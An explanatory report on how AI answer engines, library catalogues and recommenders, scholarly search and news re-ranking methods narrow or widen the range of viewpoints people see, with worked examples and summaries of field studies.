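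AI systems differ widely in how readily they take sides. On the sensitive queries in Grossman's study, 33.4% of AI Overviews took a stance, compared with 5.6% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. *MillStone* (2025) found differences of more than 80 percentage points between language models on twelve controversial issues. On gun control, the two furthest apart were Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Opus 4, both made by Anthropic. Test results for one model are therefore weak evidence about another, even one from the same company.

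Checking whether the cited pages support an answer's claims won't reveal a missing view, because an answer can leave out a view even when every claim in it is supported. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery did this kind of check when they split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages didn't support 11% of them. To find out whether the summary dropped the fishers' reasons, an evaluator has to find the fishers' arguments in the pages and check whether each one appears in the answer.

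### Repeating the question

AI answers also change from one run to the next. When Kirsten's team repeated the yes-or-no questions after five minutes, with randomness set as low as each system allowed, the answer changed for 9% of questions with GPT-4o (search optional), 17% with AI Overviews and 27% with Perplexity Sonar. Over about two months, the pages AI Overviews cited for the same queries overlapped by 18%, compared with 45% for ordinary search results.

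This makes it harder to tell whether answers differ between users. If two people's AI Overviews disagree on 17% of questions, one person might see as much disagreement by asking twice. The evaluator again needs duplicate accounts like Hannák's, and many more repetitions. We can't tell from the measurements above whether Google tailors AI Overviews to individuals, because the researchers used logged-out sessions, fresh browser profiles or a search-collection service instead of users' own accounts.

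Instability could even widen the range of views that readers see as a group. If one reader's answer includes the fishers and another's doesn't, the two together get a wider range than if both got the same answer, but neither would know the other version existed.

The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also describe models that are no longer current, so they are more useful as a guide to what to test than as a description of today's systems.

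### Does chatting lead people to confirm their views?

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans research a contested topic, such as student loan forgiveness, with either a basic web search or a chatbot built on GPT-4. Both tools drew on the same 47 documents for each topic, roughly balanced between the two sides. The researchers counted each person's queries that favoured their existing view and subtracted those that went against it.

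The difference was 1.5% of queries with web search and 15% with the chatbot, or 16% if the chatbot showed its sources. People made about three and a half queries each, so the chatbot difference amounts to roughly one extra confirming query for every two people. Afterwards, chatbot users also favoured an article on their own side over an opposing one more strongly than web searchers did. But their attitudes hadn't changed more than web searchers' had, and their essays were no more one-sided.

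This is reasonable evidence that chatting changes how people ask, and weaker evidence that it polarises them. The groups were small, and the researchers didn't measure reactions to such articles before the search. In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot designed to share the user's opinion made the confirming queries more common.

Leung and Urminsky's work suggests that one-sided questions affect people's beliefs in chat too. They showed 774 people ChatGPT 3.5's responses to opposite queries. Beliefs about nuclear energy, crime rates and petrol prices differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which responses people saw, even though the responses acknowledged the other side. In another test, people asked ChatGPT their own questions about age and mental ability. Those who got balanced answers ended up with different beliefs from those who got narrower ones, and found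 the answers just as useful.

A blank chat box also requires people to know what to ask. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) compared people looking for events with a chatbot, conventional filters or both. Those with only the chatbot had to write queries based on what they believed was available, and the results reflected those beliefs. They took longer and were less satisfied, while people with both tools did almost as well as those with only filters. Studying a political dispute is a different task, but it poses a similar difficulty, because someone who doesn't know that fishers have a view on the wind farm is unlikely to ask for it.

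### When AI answers widen what people see

The best evidence that AI answers can broaden people's information comes from a field experiment at *The Washington Post*. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's site between 1 October and 7 November 2024. Everyone got ordinary results from the same archive. Above these results, a randomly chosen group also got an AI answer from a test version of the newspaper's tool, Ask The Post AI, citing up to five articles.

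Lee and colleagues converted the entropy of each reader's topics into an "effective number", the number of equally read topics that would give the same entropy. This number rose from 4.58 to 5.55 with AI answers. The ten most popular topics' share of the average reader's consumption fell from 40.7% to 36.7%, while the share of readers who encountered at least one widely read topic rose from 37% to 55%. So individual readers got more variety and had more in common. Participants in the Daily Me debate tend to treat this combination as impossible.

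Most of this gain depends on counting an answer as read once it appears on the screen. Among the articles people opened, the variety of topics per reader didn't detectably change. Some readers will have skipped the answers, so the true gain is probably between the two estimates.

The study also measured topics, not viewpoints, and worked out each answer's topics from the articles the answer cited. If an answer cited the fishers' article but left out everything they said, the study would still count the article's topic as one the reader had seen. The archive came from a single newspaper, so the answers could only widen people's reading within what the *Post* had already published. The newspaper could check whether readers also got a wider range of opinion by labelling the viewpoints in the stored answers, without running a new experiment.

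## Checking library catalogues and scholarly search

A library draws on many more publishers than a newspaper's archive does, but its readers still depend on what it has bought. Suppose the fishers' cooperative collects its articles in a short book. Even after a library acquires and catalogues it, the search system has to rank it high enough for people to see. The library's recommender might then suggest it to people who would never have searched for it.

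### Buying and classifying

US public libraries buy many of their books through large distributors. Walsh, Rey and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms in the Stacks*, describe how these companies also came to supply catalogue records and software that forecasts loans. Libraries use the forecasts to decide which books to buy and which to remove from crowded shelves. They could fail to buy the fishers' book, or remove it if they have it, because a distributor may not stock it and the software has no past loans to base a forecast on.

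Most libraries also get their subject headings from distributors or central services, and the headings can leave out what a book is about. The Seattle Public Library's headings for Salman Rushdie's *The Satanic Verses* include plane crash survivors and London, but not Islam. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the Library of Congress headings include slavery, while the publisher's codes classify it only as literary fiction. For *Fun Home*, Alison Bechdel's graphic memoir, the publisher's codes include its LGBTQ theme, but the Library of Congress headings don't. So a subject search can find a book in one library and miss it in another that also owns it.

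Classification numbers can separate books that belong together. *Bias, Diversity, and Challenges to Fairness in Classification and Automated Text Analysis* (Berendt, Karadeniz and colleagues, 2023) describes how many libraries in the 1930s filed the work of the Black poet James Weldon Johnson under the number for colonisation. Dorothy Porter, a librarian at Howard University, noticed this and reclassified such books by their content. More recently, a school librarian in Virginia found books on Christmas and Easter under social sciences but those on Eid, Rosh Hashanah and Diwali under "other religions", and moved all the holiday books to one place.

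Cataloguing software may repeat choices like these. The German National Library uses AI that learns from existing subject cataloguing to assign categories to new material. If past cataloguers filed books by fishers under local history, the software could do the same with this one, and a subject search for wind power would miss it. Berendt and colleagues knew of no published measurements of how language models affect library classification, so the size of this risk is unknown.

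### Search boxes and suggestions

Many libraries have a discovery system, a single search box that covers the catalogue and the articles the library licenses. These systems typically give more weight to a match in the title or subject heading than to one deep in the text, and many rank newer items higher. Some include an AI research assistant, which can leave out a view at the same steps as any other AI answer engine.

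Recommenders based on loans work more like the collaborative filters described earlier. The most detailed evidence on them comes from *Bias in book recommendation* (Daniil, 2026), a doctoral thesis funded by the KB, the national library of the Netherlands. Daniil audited Booklens, which Danish public libraries use. On the national library site, a book's page can show up to ten others under the heading "Reminds of". The list is the same for everyone, so it can't create a filter bubble in the strict sense, but it can still narrow what people find.

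Booklens treats two books as similar if the same people borrowed them or clicked on them in the same session. It also uses the author's name and mood tags, such as "fast-paced", that experts have given to a few thousand mostly Danish novels. It suggests only books that are in the same language and have a cover image, with at most two by one author.

Daniil drew a random sample of 10,000 books from the 1.8 million that people had clicked on at least once between 2015 and 2025. Half the books in the sample had three clicks or fewer. She requested the list for each book, then compared the sampled books with the listed ones by their clicks and their authors' nationalities.

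The suggested books averaged 301 clicks, and the sampled books averaged 18. This exaggerates the gap a little, because the sample includes books for which Booklens had too little data to make a list. The sampled books that did get a list averaged 36 clicks, so the suggestions were about eight times as popular as the books that prompted them.

| Authors | Change in share from sample to suggestions | Books that got no list |
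|---|---|---|
| Danish, Greenlandic and Faroese | +116% | 39% |
| Norwegian and Swedish | +2% | 50% |
| US, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand | −28% | 53% |
| Other known nationalities | −44% | 68% |

Daniil's averages imply that about 54% of the sampled books had no list of suggestions. If every list had matched the nationality of the book above it, the missing lists alone would have cut the share of authors in the last row by roughly 30%. Much of their loss therefore probably comes from books without lists, and reordering the suggestions wouldn't fix that.

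Requiring a cover image means that a home-made book without one in the system would never be suggested to anyone, regardless of its content or readers. Across the settings Daniil tried, dropping this requirement cut the typical popularity of the suggested books from 312 clicks to 192, and authors in the last row lost 37% of their share instead of 42.5%. Giving more weight to the mood tags also lowered the popularity of the suggested books, but it didn't help those authors, since the tags mainly cover Danish fiction.

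Nationality is only a rough stand-in for perspective, since a Danish fisher and a Danish wind company count as the same. Daniil could also establish nationality for only 60% of the books.

### How the set-up changes the result

Daniil found popularity bias in every version of Booklens she tested. Her laboratory experiments give stronger evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is, and they show why an evaluator should try several versions.

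One experiment used Book-Crossing, a public set of book ratings from 2004, and an algorithm that recommends what similar readers liked. A setting controls how many similar readers must have rated a book before the algorithm can recommend it. When Daniil raised this minimum from one to two, books that only one similar reader had rated could no longer be recommended, and the correlation between a book's popularity and how often the algorithm recommended it rose from 0.07 to 0.45. The change also improved accuracy, so a developer could easily choose the higher minimum without noticing its effect on obscure books.

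Even the choice of software package can reverse the finding. With the same ratings and nominally the same version of matrix factorisation, one package recommended books 40% less popular than those in users' histories, and another recommended books 47% more popular.

Cleaning the data can also add bias before any algorithm runs. Researchers often drop books with fewer than five ratings. In the Book-Crossing dataset, dropping these books along with the least and most active users raised the share of books by American authors from 36% to 68.5%. Part of that increase arose because the author's nationality was unknown for over a third of the books before filtering, but for under a tenth afterwards. Among books whose author's nationality was known, the share rose from about 55% to about 75%.

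Most of the collaborative filters that Daniil trained on the cleaned ratings raised the share of American authors further. But in Denmark, American authors were in a group that lost exposure. A library therefore can't learn much about its own recommender from a test on other readers.

### What commercial diversity audits miss

Several book distributors also sell diversity audits, which measure how well a library's collection represents different groups. Walsh and colleagues surveyed 99 US public library workers and interviewed 14. In the survey, 68% said their library had done such an audit, and 40 respondents said their library had used a commercial one. The true share is probably lower, because respondents chose to take part. Still, *Library Journal* found that the share of public libraries that had done an audit rose from 5.5% in 2019 to 46% in 2022.

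Audit software compares a library's holdings with the vendor's own lists and with subject headings, then reports how many books fall into categories such as "Black Interest". In early 2025, Ingram charged $4,200 for an audit covering all age groups, while OverDrive's came free with a subscription. Librarians valued the speed, and 82% of those who rated the audits found them effective as evidence to show others. Some used the results to show critics that their collections were similar to those of other libraries.

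The commercial audits use crude categories. One report filed *What Really Happened in Wuhan*, an Australian journalist's book about the origins of Covid-19, under "Asian Interest". A librarian looking for Indigenous and Middle Eastern non-fiction got mostly cookbooks. Another wanted to know how well the collection served a growing Bengali community, but the audits had no Bengali category.

An audit also covers only what the company knows about. Ingram's audit covered English-language print books that Ingram sold, so it could miss the fishers' book even if the library had it on display. Comparing the library with an average one won't reveal that the book is missing if the other libraries lack it too.

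The audits usually end with a list of books to buy from the same company. Half the people surveyed were concerned about this conflict of interest. One respondent was unconcerned because the auditor, collectionHQ, didn't sell books, but seemed not to know that Baker & Taylor, a book distributor, owned it. Ingram ranked its suggestions by how well they sold to libraries, so libraries that follow them may each gain variety but all buy the same few books.

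These audits are a reasonable first check for large demographic gaps, but they reveal little about the range of opinion because they count themes and identities, not the positions that books take. They also cover only what a library holds, so a library could score well with books that nobody can find in its catalogue.

### Ranking papers by citations

In scholarly search, citations are another measure of popularity. Google Scholar takes into account how often and how recently others have cited a paper, and many databases let people sort results by citation count. Researchers tend to cite what they find first, so citations reinforce rankings as clicks do, except that a citation count never falls.

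Sorting by total citations favours older papers. By 2026, a 2012 paper on wind farms and fish stocks that gains 10 citations a year has 140, so it ranks above a 2024 paper that gains 30 a year and has 60. Ranking papers by citations per year within one field would be fairer, though citations that attack a paper would still raise its rank.

The sociologist James Evans argued in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008) that online access had narrowed what scholars cite. Using a database of 34 million articles, he found that as more journal issues went online, authors cited newer articles and concentrated their citations on fewer articles and journals. He suggested that leafing through print had forced scholars to come across work they weren't looking for, while searching and following links led them quickly to the prevailing opinion.

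Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault disputed this in *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007* (2009), finding that citations were spreading over a larger share of papers. The two results could both be true, because Evans related citations to how much had gone online, while his critics measured the overall trend, which also reflects changes such as longer reference lists. Citations could have spread out over the century, but less than they would have without online search. Still, anyone who cites Evans as proof that science as a whole was narrowing has to explain why citations became less concentrated overall.

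### Do AI tools narrow what scientists study?

Evans also co-wrote the best-known study of AI's effect on research topics, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The team searched 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations.

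To measure breadth, the researchers turned each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then took batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper:

extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of a paper and c is the centre. The typical extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers were also less evenly spread over topics, and citations to them were more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 compared with 0.690 for other papers.

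The 4.63% figure compares AI papers, which made up only 0.75% of the total, with other papers. People often misread it as a change in science since AI arrived. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), for example, says the volume of topics studied has narrowed by that amount. AI also needs plenty of data, so scientists may use it mostly in fields that were already crowded. Hao and colleagues found that data-rich areas did attract more AI work, and they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause.

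Some of their results even point towards widening. Papers that cited an AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than papers that cited a non-AI one, as one would expect if AI papers supply tools that many fields can use. The method also misses scientists who use AI predictions without mentioning them in the title or abstract.

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, reached a similar conclusion about concentration using a different method on 227 million works. They also found that AI-supported papers had more retractions in most fields. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use with greater novelty. Both findings can be true, because fifty papers could each be the first to apply AI to a particular fish species while all relying on the same satellite data and ignoring what fishers know.

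There is good evidence that AI papers cluster, but much weaker evidence that AI has made science narrower. These studies look at AI as a research method, so they don't show whether an AI research assistant narrows what people read. A library would have to test that itself.

### Finding the stage with the largest loss

A library can compare its shelf, its search results and its loans for one contested subject at a time.

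1. List what exists on the subject, including works from small presses and local groups. The library's own catalogue and its distributor's database can't reveal what both of them lack.
2. Have people label each work by its position and reasons, without relying on its subject headings.
3. Run the queries that readers type, including one-sided ones, and weight the results by position. Do the same for the recommender's lists, and count the books that get no list.
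4. Add up a year's loans by title, which doesn't require anyone's borrowing history.
5. Divide the viewpoint's share at each stage by its share at the stage before.

For the fishers, the results might look like this:

| Stage | Fishers' share | Kept from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Existing works | 10% | – |
| On the shelf | 5% | 50% |
| In search results | 1.2% | 24% |
| Among loans | 1% | 83% |

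Search loses the largest share of what reaches it (last column), though buying loses the most in percentage points (5, compared with 3.8 for search). The share is the better guide because a later stage can only lose what an earlier one has left. The counts behind these percentages may be tiny. If the shelf has 80 works and four are by fishers, one more purchase changes the result noticeably, so the library should report the counts as well.

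The library can next search for those four works by their exact titles. If they don't appear, their records are missing or faulty. If they appear by title but not in a search for "offshore wind fishing", the likely problem is their subject headings. If they appear in that search but only on the third page, the problem is the ranking. For articles, the library can also sort the same results by relevance, date and citations to see which order pushes the view too far down the list.

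A large loss at the last stage might mean that readers aren't interested or that they never noticed the books. As with a recommender, random exposure can help tell these apart. The library could display a random half of its rarely borrowed titles for a month and compare their loans with those of the other half.

### Neutrality, demand and promotion

Librarians disagree about what to do with such results, partly because they mean different things by a balanced collection. In *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people at Dutch public media organisations, four of them at a library, and asked each to pick a diverse set of five items from fifteen. Their ideas of diversity varied so much that the researchers doubt a standard definition is possible. The paper also contrasts proportional and equal representation, which resemble the participatory and deliberative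 targets described earlier. The two would give the fishers very different amounts of shelf space, though both sound neutral.

Libraries have good reason to follow demand, since public money pays for the books, and Daniil accepts that recommending popular ones may be a valid way to get people reading. But loans, like clicks, partly reflect what was easy to find, so following demand is less neutral than it can look. If a library discards the fishers' book after two years without a loan, and the catalogue had it under the wrong heading all that time, the lack of loans doesn't mean that readers rejected it.

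If some works are to be promoted deliberately, someone has to choose which ones deserve it. Daniil notes that Danish libraries have a mission to pass on Danish culture, which may justify favouring Danish authors. She argues that libraries should aim for control over their systems and clear standards rather than a complete absence of bias. If a library leaves the choice to a supplier, the supplier still has to make it. When Hawaii outsourced its book selection in the 1990s, one librarian compared this to "putting Safeway in charge of the school lunch program".

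Some repairs, such as correcting a wrong heading, don't depend on settling this argument, because they help anyone who searches for the subject, whatever they think of wind farms. Purchases and recommendations are harder because the budget and the space on a list are limited. A library that promotes the fishers' book can at least label it as a staff choice, so readers know that a person picked it and can ask why.

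## Re-ranking results for variety

A news app builds a new list for every reader, so it needs a rule that adds variety automatically, much as a librarian might by putting the fishers' book on display. Developers usually add this rule at the re-ranking stage.

*Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), Corrêa da Silva and Jannach's survey of 53 papers, found that researchers most often re-rank the 100 highest-scoring items. If the fishers' article is number 101, no re-ranking setting will bring it back. *Democratizing News Recommenders* argues that its gains in variety required changing how the system picks candidates. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a developer can also use more computing to re-rank 1,000 items. But an evaluator should check that the missing viewpoint is among the candidates before blaming the re-ranking.

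### Marginal relevance, step by step

Maximal marginal relevance is one of the oldest methods. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation*, trace it to a 1998 paper by Carbonell and Goldstein. It works like this:

1. Put the most relevant article first.
2. Give each remaining article a score of λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity, where similarity is to the closest article already on the list.
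3. Add the article with the highest score, then repeat step 2 until the list is full.

The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value puts more weight on relevance.

Suppose an app has five articles about the wind farm and room to show three. Three of the five support the project (view A) and have relevance scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85. One says the project costs too much (view B, 0.70), and one gives the fishers' case (view C, 0.60). Similarity is 0.9 between articles with the same view and 0.2 between articles with different views. The app picks the 0.90 article first. With λ = 0.7, the others then score as follows.

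| Article | Score for second place | Score for third place |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.88) | 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.346 | 0.346 |
| A (0.85) | 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.325 | 0.325 |
| B (0.70) | 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.430 | Already on the list |
| C (0.60) | 0.7 × 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.360 | 0.360 |

The top three are A, B and C. With λ = 0.9, the second and third A articles score 0.702 and 0.675, both above B's 0.610, so the top three are all A.

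The fishers' article barely makes third place, and would lose it to another A article if λ rose above about 0.71 or if its relevance score fell below 0.58. Relevance scores often come from past clicks, so a system that has rarely shown the fishers' articles may well underestimate their relevance. Marginal relevance reduces repetition, but it doesn't reserve a place for any view. An evaluator should therefore try a range of weights and note the weight at which each view drops out of the results.

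The similarity measure matters just as much. If the software compares wording, it may treat articles for and against a cable route as near-duplicates, and the method would then tend to remove one side of the argument.

### Scoring the whole list at once

Marginal relevance compares each article only with the closest one on the list. A determinantal point process instead scores a whole set of articles together. The software builds a table in which the entry for articles i and j is

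Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ × qⱼ × sᵢⱼ

where q is relevance and s is similarity (1 for an article compared with itself). The probability of choosing a set is proportional to the determinant of that set's part of the table. A determinant is a single number calculated from a square table, and here it shrinks as the articles become more alike.

For two articles, the determinant is q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²). The two most relevant A articles score 0.119, while the best A article and the B article score 0.381, so the mixed pair is about three times as likely. For three articles, the set A, B, C scores 0.128, the best set with two A articles and B scores 0.056, and all three A articles score 0.013.

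There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten articles from 100, so developers use shortcuts to find a high-scoring set. Like marginal relevance, this method favours variety without aiming for any particular mix.

### Calibrating to a target mix

Calibration aims for a particular mix. In 2018 the Netflix researcher Harald Steck proposed that if someone has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, about 70% of their recommendations should be romances and 30% action films. Ranking for accuracy alone can fill the whole list with romances if a romance is the best guess for every place.

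A varied list can still be more useful. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) shows this with a model of a viewer who wants a romance 70% of the time and an action film 30% of the time. The viewer will watch only one film, so a second romance helps only if it is better than the first. In the model, the second film in a genre adds half as much value as the first, the third adds a third as much, and so on. The first action film therefore adds more value than the third romance (0.30 against 0.7 ÷ 3 = 0.23). Filling ten places this way gives seven romances and three action films, exactly Steck's mix.

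Most calibration methods follow Steck's steps:

1. Work out the target shares, P, usually from the user's history.
2. Take the highest-scoring items from an ordinary recommender.
3. Build the list one item at a time. Each time, add the item that gives the highest value of (1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × KL(P, Q), where Q is the list's own shares and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier.

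Here λ is the weight on matching the target, so a high value means the opposite of what it means in marginal relevance. Anyone comparing two systems' settings should check which convention each uses.

### Guaranteed shares of exposure

An operator can also set a minimum for each viewpoint. If attention falls with position, the minimum should apply to exposure rather than to the number of articles:

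share of exposure = weight of the viewpoint's positions ÷ weight of all positions

With weights of 1 divided by rank, ten positions have a total weight of 2.93. One fishers' article gets 11.4% of the exposure in third place and 8.5% in fourth. To guarantee the fishers 10%, the software fills the list by relevance, but before filling each position it checks whether it could still reach the minimum later. If the fishers have only one article and it isn't in the first two places, it has to go third.

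The operator could also meet the minimum across many lists. Putting the fishers' article first for three readers in ten gives it 10.2% of all exposure, but the other seven may never see it. An operator who promises "10% exposure" should therefore specify whether that applies to each reader or to all readers together.

Guaranteeing a view a place in the results is stronger than the other methods because a low relevance score can't cancel the guarantee. But it will also promote a dull or badly written article if nothing else represents the view. The operator can set a minimum quality and give the place to another article if none for that view meets it.

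### Who sets the target

The formulas work with any target, so someone has to choose one. The software toolkit *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) lets developers try different target mixes, but its published experiments use only stored data.

The reader's history is the usual choice for calibration, although it depends partly on what the system showed.

Editors can also limit what the software does. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how editors at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten place the first four articles on the front page by hand, along with three or four further down. They also choose the pool of articles that the software ranks, with a minimum number of certain types, such as opinion pieces. This minimum ensures that the pool contains opinion pieces, but not that any given reader sees them.

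A public broadcaster might start from its mission and give each main position on the wind farm equal space. Another option is to follow the population. If a survey finds that 3% of people share the fishers' view, a ten-article list has room for 0.3 of an article, or one article in roughly every third list. This seems fair as a count of opinions, but it ignores how much each group stands to lose. (Guaranteeing places to groups of users in proportion to their size raises further problems.)

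These targets can be combined. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe a proposal to mix the user's own target with one set by experts. In the earlier example, the reader's clicks split 80, 10, 10 and 0% across the four viewpoints, and the catalogue split 40, 30, 20 and 10%. Averaging the two splits gives 60, 20, 15 and 5%. The fishers would then appear in about half of the ten-article lists, instead of none.

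### What readers did with more varied news

Most of these methods have never been tried on real readers. In the calibration survey, 88% of the papers tested their methods only on stored data, and just one reported a field test. In that test, calibration promoted less popular items without lowering the click rate.

Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021) ran the test closest to the problem of missing viewpoints, reported in *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*. They worked with Blendle, a Dutch news service, and used marginal relevance to re-rank opinion pieces by their framing. The software used each article's opening to identify the problem described, the middle to identify the causes given and the tone of the judgements, and the end to identify the remedies suggested. It then calculated how much each pair of articles differed on these four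 aspects.

For two weeks, 2,076 active users saw three recommendations below certain articles. One group's recommendations depended only on relevance (λ = 1) and the other's only on difference in framing (λ = 0). All the recommendations came from a set of articles on the same topic.

| Result | Relevance only | Framing only |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 100 readers who finished the original article | 31 | 25 |
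| Click rate for each recommended article | 11% | 8.7% |
| Share of opened articles that readers finished | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Share of finishers who marked the article as a favourite | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. It amounts to a loss of about a fifth of the clicks, which is fairly small for a ranking that ignored relevance completely. A setting that mixed relevance and variety might have lost fewer. People who opened the varied articles seem to have read and liked them about as much as the other group did theirs. However, the participants were people who often clicked on recommendations, and 18 of the 24 original articles were about the coronavirus.

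It is less clear that readers got a wider range of opinion, and nobody asked them whether they had noticed more viewpoints. The software sorted causes and remedies into subject categories, so a call to build a wind farm and a call to cancel it could both count as "energy". In a test on stored articles, the diversity score rose from 0.55 to 0.79, but the score measured differences in topic, using the same topic model as the re-ranking. The varied lists also came from fewer publishers, perhaps because the software kept choosing the same few unusual articles.

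Other field tests have mixed topics or sections rather than viewpoints. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) describes a two-week test on the Dutch news site NU.nl. The site's editors worried that personalisation would narrow the topics people saw, so the developers made the software take the best article from each topic in turn. With only six topics, this often gave readers articles from topics they didn't care about, and two articles from the same topic could be nearly identical.

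The developers compared this topic rotation with a method that starts with the most relevant articles and repeatedly removes the one most similar to the rest. When a language model measured the similarity, the lists became more varied, clicks rose, and readers rated the recommendations as more relevant. The title slightly overstates the result. The topic rotation used as the baseline already adds variety, so the test doesn't show that variety beats an ordinary relevance ranking.

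The baseline also matters at Aftenposten, where the usual ranking is based on popularity, recency and past click rates. Over 34 days in the winter of 2023–24, about 58,000 subscribers got either that ranking or one in which a personal score made up 20% of the total. Personalisation spread articles slightly more evenly across the newspaper's sections. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.650 to 0.615 for articles shown and from 0.552 to 0.542 for articles clicked.

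The share of displayed articles that people clicked rose from 52% to 60%, mostly because people scrolled less. They saw 11.7% fewer articles and clicked on 1.2% more. The Gini coefficient pools all readers, so it could fall even if each reader's list became narrower. Still, the result shows that a little personalisation can spread attention more widely than showing everyone what is popular.

A five-week trial of a daily newsletter with 120 American readers provides the clearest evidence that a target mix can change what people read. Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, calibrated one version to the topics each reader had clicked on before. A second version also matched the Associated Press's balance of domestic and world news that day. It widened both what people saw and what they read. The sample was small, and world news isn't the same as another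 viewpoint, but the method could work equally well with viewpoint labels.

### When readers don't open the variety

A system can recommend varied articles without broadening what people read. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, studied six months of logs from a news app and found that clicks were concentrated in fewer categories than the recommendations.

Part of that gap arises simply because readers click on fewer articles than they are recommended. Someone who clicks on three articles can't cover ten categories, however broad her interests. Park therefore compared each reader's clicks with random samples of the same size from her recommendations. The gap shrank but did not disappear. Among 251 readers with enough data, the sum of squared category shares, a measure of concentration, was 0.082 higher for clicks than for the samples. That is like going from five equally read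 categories to about three and a half.

Only 11% of clicks went to articles on the reader's recommendation list for that day, compared with the 9% expected by chance. The rest went to articles readers found in other ways, such as through headlines and category pages. Even a perfect re-ranking of that list would therefore directly affect only about a ninth of what people read.

An evaluator can detect this failure by comparing variety among displayed articles with variety among clicked articles, using samples of equal size. If only the displayed variety improves, changing where the articles appear is a good first step. In *Nudges for news recommenders*, Mattis, Heitz and colleagues (2025) ran a seven-day experiment with a British news app and found that placing environmental articles prominently made people more likely to choose them and remember their content. Rewriting the articles in simpler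 language had no significant effect, and neither change made readers less satisfied.

Sun and colleagues also had a language model rewrite headlines and summaries to connect unfamiliar stories to a reader's interests, with mixed results. Linking a story to a related one the reader had already read worked better than mentioning the reader's favourite topics. In an earlier pilot, the software linked an article about the death of Virginia Giuffre, who had accused Jeffrey Epstein of sexual abuse, to one about new leadership at 7-Eleven, and presented both as stories of "determination". The team then set a stricter threshold for linking stories.

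The evaluator should test what people learned as well as counting clicks, since people may open an opposing article and only become angry at it.

### False balance

People can reasonably disagree about how to weigh cheap electricity against fishing jobs, so a list should show several views on that question. Giving equal space to both sides makes less sense if one side's factual claims are wrong. Long before recommenders, newspapers had this problem when they gave people who denied global warming as much space as climate scientists.

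Re-ranking for variety can easily give space to false claims. If view C in the worked example were the claim that wind turbines cause cancer, marginal relevance would still put the article third, given the same relevance and similarity figures. The method may even favour false claims, because an article that contradicts all the others is also unlike them. Guaranteeing every position a share would make this worse, since anyone could get space by inventing a new position.

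The best protection is to check factual claims before re-ranking and set viewpoint targets only for the articles that pass. Stray and colleagues did something similar in one version of their feed experiment, adding news from 95 sources chosen for credibility and political variety. That version reduced affective polarisation, so variety doesn't require lowering the standard of evidence.

Such a filter can also exclude the fishers unfairly. If nobody has studied their fishing grounds, they may have no published evidence that the wind farm would reduce their catch. Because an untested claim is different from one the evidence contradicts, the app could show the fishers' article with a note that the effect on catches is unknown, and still leave out the cancer claim.

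A diversity score doesn't detect false balance, and may well improve when re-ranking introduces it. To detect it, the evaluator can have people fact-check a sample of the articles that re-ranking added and a sample of those it removed. If the added articles contain more false claims than the removed ones, re-ranking is making the results more varied but less accurate.

### Calibration to a narrow history

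Calibration can protect a reader's minor interests, but it can't add a viewpoint that is missing from her history. If all her clicks were on articles supporting the wind farm, the target is 100% support, and any article that doesn't support it moves the list away from that target. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach warn that calibration can even reduce variety for people with a single interest, because an uncalibrated list might have included something else by accident.

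This failure is easy to miss because the calibration score looks excellent. The evaluator should also measure how far each list is from the catalogue or another outside target, and report the results separately for readers with narrow and broad histories. In a combined average, a gain for readers with broad histories can offset a loss for those with narrow ones.

How much re-ranking can add also depends on how varied a person's reading already is. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* tested its method on two sets of reading histories. The average reader had already seen 11.8 different frames in one set and only 3.8 in the other. The method added more new frames for the second group, which had more room to gain. A company that tests only on people who already read widely may therefore conclude that re-ranking does little.

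Mixing the reader's history with another target, as in the 60, 20, 15 and 5% example, allows the results to include views missing from that history. Ignoring very old clicks might also help if the reader's interests have changed.

### Why a few random articles may not help

*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* tested whether adding a few random items widens a feed, using 200 simulated film viewers controlled by a language model. In one run the viewers tried to broaden their viewing, and in another they relied on the recommendations. The researchers divided the number of film categories shown in the first run by the number shown in the second. A higher ratio is supposed to mean that a bubble is easier to escape.

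Replacing some recommendations with random films lowered the ratio at first. The ratio was lowest when about 30% of the films were random and returned to its starting level only at about 70%.

The result is weak evidence because the ratio can fall while everybody sees more variety. If the two runs show 12 and 8 categories, the ratio is 1.5. If random films add three categories to each, the ratio drops to 15 ÷ 11, or 1.36. A completely random recommender also scored 1.35, although it ignores what viewers do. The ratio probably depends partly on how many pages of recommendations the viewers looked through.

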